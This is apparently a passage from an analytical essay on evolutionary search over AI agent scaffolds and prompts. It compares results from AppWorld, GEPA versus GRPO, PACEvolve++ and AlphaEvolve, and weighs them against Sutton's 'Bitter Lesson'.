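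Whether a new model makes a scaffold obsolete depends on what the scaffold does. Some changes compensate for a weakness of one model, such as forgetting to run the tests, and lose their value when a newer model doesn't have that weakness. Others supply information that no model can know in advance, such as the format of a company's log files, and should stay useful until that format changes. Changes that shorten prompts save money with any model priced by the token. In the tests with swapped models, some evolved scaffolds still helped the new model, but often by less.

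Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second kind of change in *Position*, a paper on why deployed agents should keep improving themselves. They describe an agent that calculates response times from a cloud service's logs and begins to fail when an update renames a field. The agent could reason for longer and work out the new format each time, but writing and testing a new parser once and then reusing it would take less computation. They accept that longer reasoning works well on new problems, and object only to repeating it whenever the same failure recurs.

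They also prefer changing the scaffold to retraining the model, because people can read and undo a change to code, while retraining may damage the model's other abilities. A company can also change its scaffold locally, without sending private data to whoever trains the model. A stronger model would not remove these advantages.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, made the classic argument for relying on computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building human knowledge into an AI system often helps at first, but general methods that can use ever more computation eventually do better. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human strategy. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep benefiting from more computation.

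A scaffold written by engineers is this kind of human knowledge. The SWE-bench results fit Sutton's argument well, since strong models now do better with a single tool than older models did with carefully designed tools.

The reply is that evolution is itself a search. El and colleagues present automated agent design as an application of Sutton's lesson, because it replaces the engineer who designs scaffolds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* argues that such a search shifts part of the bottleneck from engineering to compute. AIDE² tested many ideas that an engineer might also have tried, and rejected them because of their results. For example, adding separate populations of programs lowered the research agent's grade by 0.021, and choosing between programs in tournaments judged by a model lowered it by 0.090. AIDE² could reject these ideas without a theory of why they failed,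 although each rejection relied on a noisy test.

That reply is only partly convincing. People still chose AIDE²'s tasks, wrote its starting agent and built the agent that proposed the rewrites. Sutton also argued for methods that keep improving as computation grows, and not every search does. If a search levels off after 50 rounds, the developer has no good way to use more computation on it, whereas training larger models has continued to produce gains.

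Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes nearly the opposite view to Sutton. It wants self-improvement that needs few samples and works on a national rather than a "hyperscale" computing budget. It calls this "progress through ideas, not just compute". This is a company's strategy rather than a finding, and its own example is ambiguous. When ALE-Agent won a programming contest against 804 people, Sakana AI credited "massive inference-time scaling" in one passage and denied in another that the agent had won by "burning more inference".

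### Does more evolution keep helping?

Lin and colleagues propose that evolution is a third way to scale AI systems, alongside training compute and inference compute. They define P*(C) as the best performance that any method of evolution could reach with a budget of C, holding the compute used on each task constant. Their evolution-scaling hypothesis is that

P*(C₁) < P*(C₂) whenever C₁ < C₂.

The hypothesis is partly true by definition. A developer with a larger budget can do anything that is possible with a smaller one, so P* can never fall as the budget grows. The rest of the hypothesis is that P* always rises, by however little. It would hold even if each doubling of the budget added half as much to P* as the one before, which would make evolution a poor investment fairly soon.

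The experiments are more informative. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. One model, the solver, did the tasks. Another, the evolver, analyzed the solver's failures, planned a change to the solver's tools or notes, made it, and kept it only if it passed a set of tests. The evolver learned from 50 tasks, and the researchers tested the resulting agent on 50 others.

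In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the evolver) improved an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers varied the number of evolution steps from 1 to 12, and the evolver processed ten task attempts in each step. The agent's performance rose throughout, with a large gain from the first step, whereas a simpler method that stored past workflows soon levelled off. Performance also rose with the size of the evolver, from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Smaller evolvers more often misdiagnosed failures and proposed changes that did not pass testing.

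The search was short, with 120 attempts over twelve steps, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would continue with a hundred times as many attempts. Evolution also worked better with a larger evolver, so stronger models improve evolution itself.

The same paper allows a direct comparison between evolving an agent and changing its model. The table gives the percentage of the 50 test tasks each solver completed.

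| Solver | Without evolution | Stored workflows | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 46 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 52 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 88 | 90 |

Evolved Haiku 4.5 completed 32 tasks, while plain Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done the evolving, completed 43. Lin and colleagues emphasise that evolved Haiku 4.5 beat plain Sonnet 4, but a developer who could afford Sonnet 4.5 as the evolver could have completed more tasks by giving them to it directly.

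The evolved agent might still be cheaper. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.81 per SWE-bench task and Haiku 4.5 cost $0.37. If the same ratio held on AppWorld, each completed task would cost about 40% less with evolved Haiku, not counting the cost of the search. With evolution, Sonnet 4.5 completed only two more tasks out of 50, which could easily be luck.

### Evolving prompts instead of training the model

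A developer who already has a model can also train it further on the task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with evolving the prompts. GEPA runs an agent on a few tasks and shows a model the full record of the run, including any error messages. The model then rewrites one of the agent's prompts. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the archive.

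The comparison method was GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO learns only from scores, whereas GEPA can also use text explaining why an attempt failed. Both methods started with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts on each benchmark.

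| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
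| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, but that figure is from IFBench and includes only the 678 attempts GEPA made before finding its best prompt. When its whole budget is counted, GEPA used about six times fewer attempts on average.

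The largest gains came where a better instruction could help. In HotpotQA, the agent searches for documents twice. The original prompt only called for a second query, while the evolved one specified that it should look for what the first search had missed. Skill at mathematics is harder to put into a prompt, and on AIME training scored six points higher than evolution. GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA is also surprisingly small for 24,000 attempts, so better training settings might have narrowed the gap, though GRPO got similar results whether it adjusted all the weights or only a small added set.

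Besides the cost of the attempts, an evolved prompt usually adds a cost to every task, because it is longer than the original and the developer pays for the extra tokens. Training doesn't have to lengthen the prompt. But an evolved prompt can still help after the developer switches to another model. The prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. New weights for Qwen3 8B would be useless in another company's model, and many companies don't let customers train their best models.

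One of GEPA's ablations also bears on whether a search needs an archive. GEPA may build on any prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task. This gained 12.4 points on average across four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt overall and 5.1 for choosing among the top four. The version that edited only the best prompt improved it once early on, then used up its budget without improving it again. So keeping prompts that do best on only some tasks was clearly useful here, where each candidate is a short text and testing it takes little compute.

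### Training the model during the search

In an ordinary evolutionary search, the model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through information in its prompt. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that also update the weights during the search. ThetaEvolve trains the model that writes new programs while the archive of programs grows. This worked better than always training it to improve the same starting program. TTT-Discover gives most of the credit during training to exceptional programs, because one great result matters more than a good average in a search for a discovery.

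Both need to test many candidates. They often generate 512 for a single training step, while an efficient evolutionary search without training may need only a few hundred in total. Testing this many is practical if a computer can score a program in seconds, but not if each test requires training another model for an hour.

PACEvolve++ trains a small model, the advisor, to propose ideas, judge whether they are new and choose one. A stronger model with fixed weights writes the code. If the advisor also wrote the code, a good idea could fail because of a programming mistake, and training would teach the advisor to avoid that idea.

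The advisor's training also changes as the search goes on. GRPO gives candidate i the credit

(Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its score, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Suppose four early candidates score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their credits are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Late in a search, four candidates might score 0.901, 0.902, 0.903 and 0.904. Their credits are exactly the same, although the differences may be pure noise. PACEvolve++ therefore leaves out the division by σ. As the search narrows, it shifts to crediting each candidate for how much it raises the best score in a small group, since by then only a new best program matters.

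Yan and colleagues report faster progress and better results than existing searches, both with and without training, on balancing the load between parts of a large model, recommending products and predicting the fitness of proteins. But the compute used to train an advisor for one problem helps only with that problem. If the advisor also worked well on other problems, that compute would be spread over many uses, as it is for an evolved agent.

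### Programs that run at enormous scale

An evolved program gets the most use when it runs in all of a company's data centres. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the same saving would be worth $70 million a year, which would cover the cost of almost any search. A stronger model could not replace the rule, because the rule has to run quickly and with little compute on every scheduling decision.

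Google DeepMind also reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini, the company's own model. This made the multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a training run that cost $100 million, this would save about $1 million.

Such a search makes the next model cheaper to train, and AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so search and models can improve each other. But a 1% saving is far too small to set off rapid growth by itself, and later savings will probably be harder to find.
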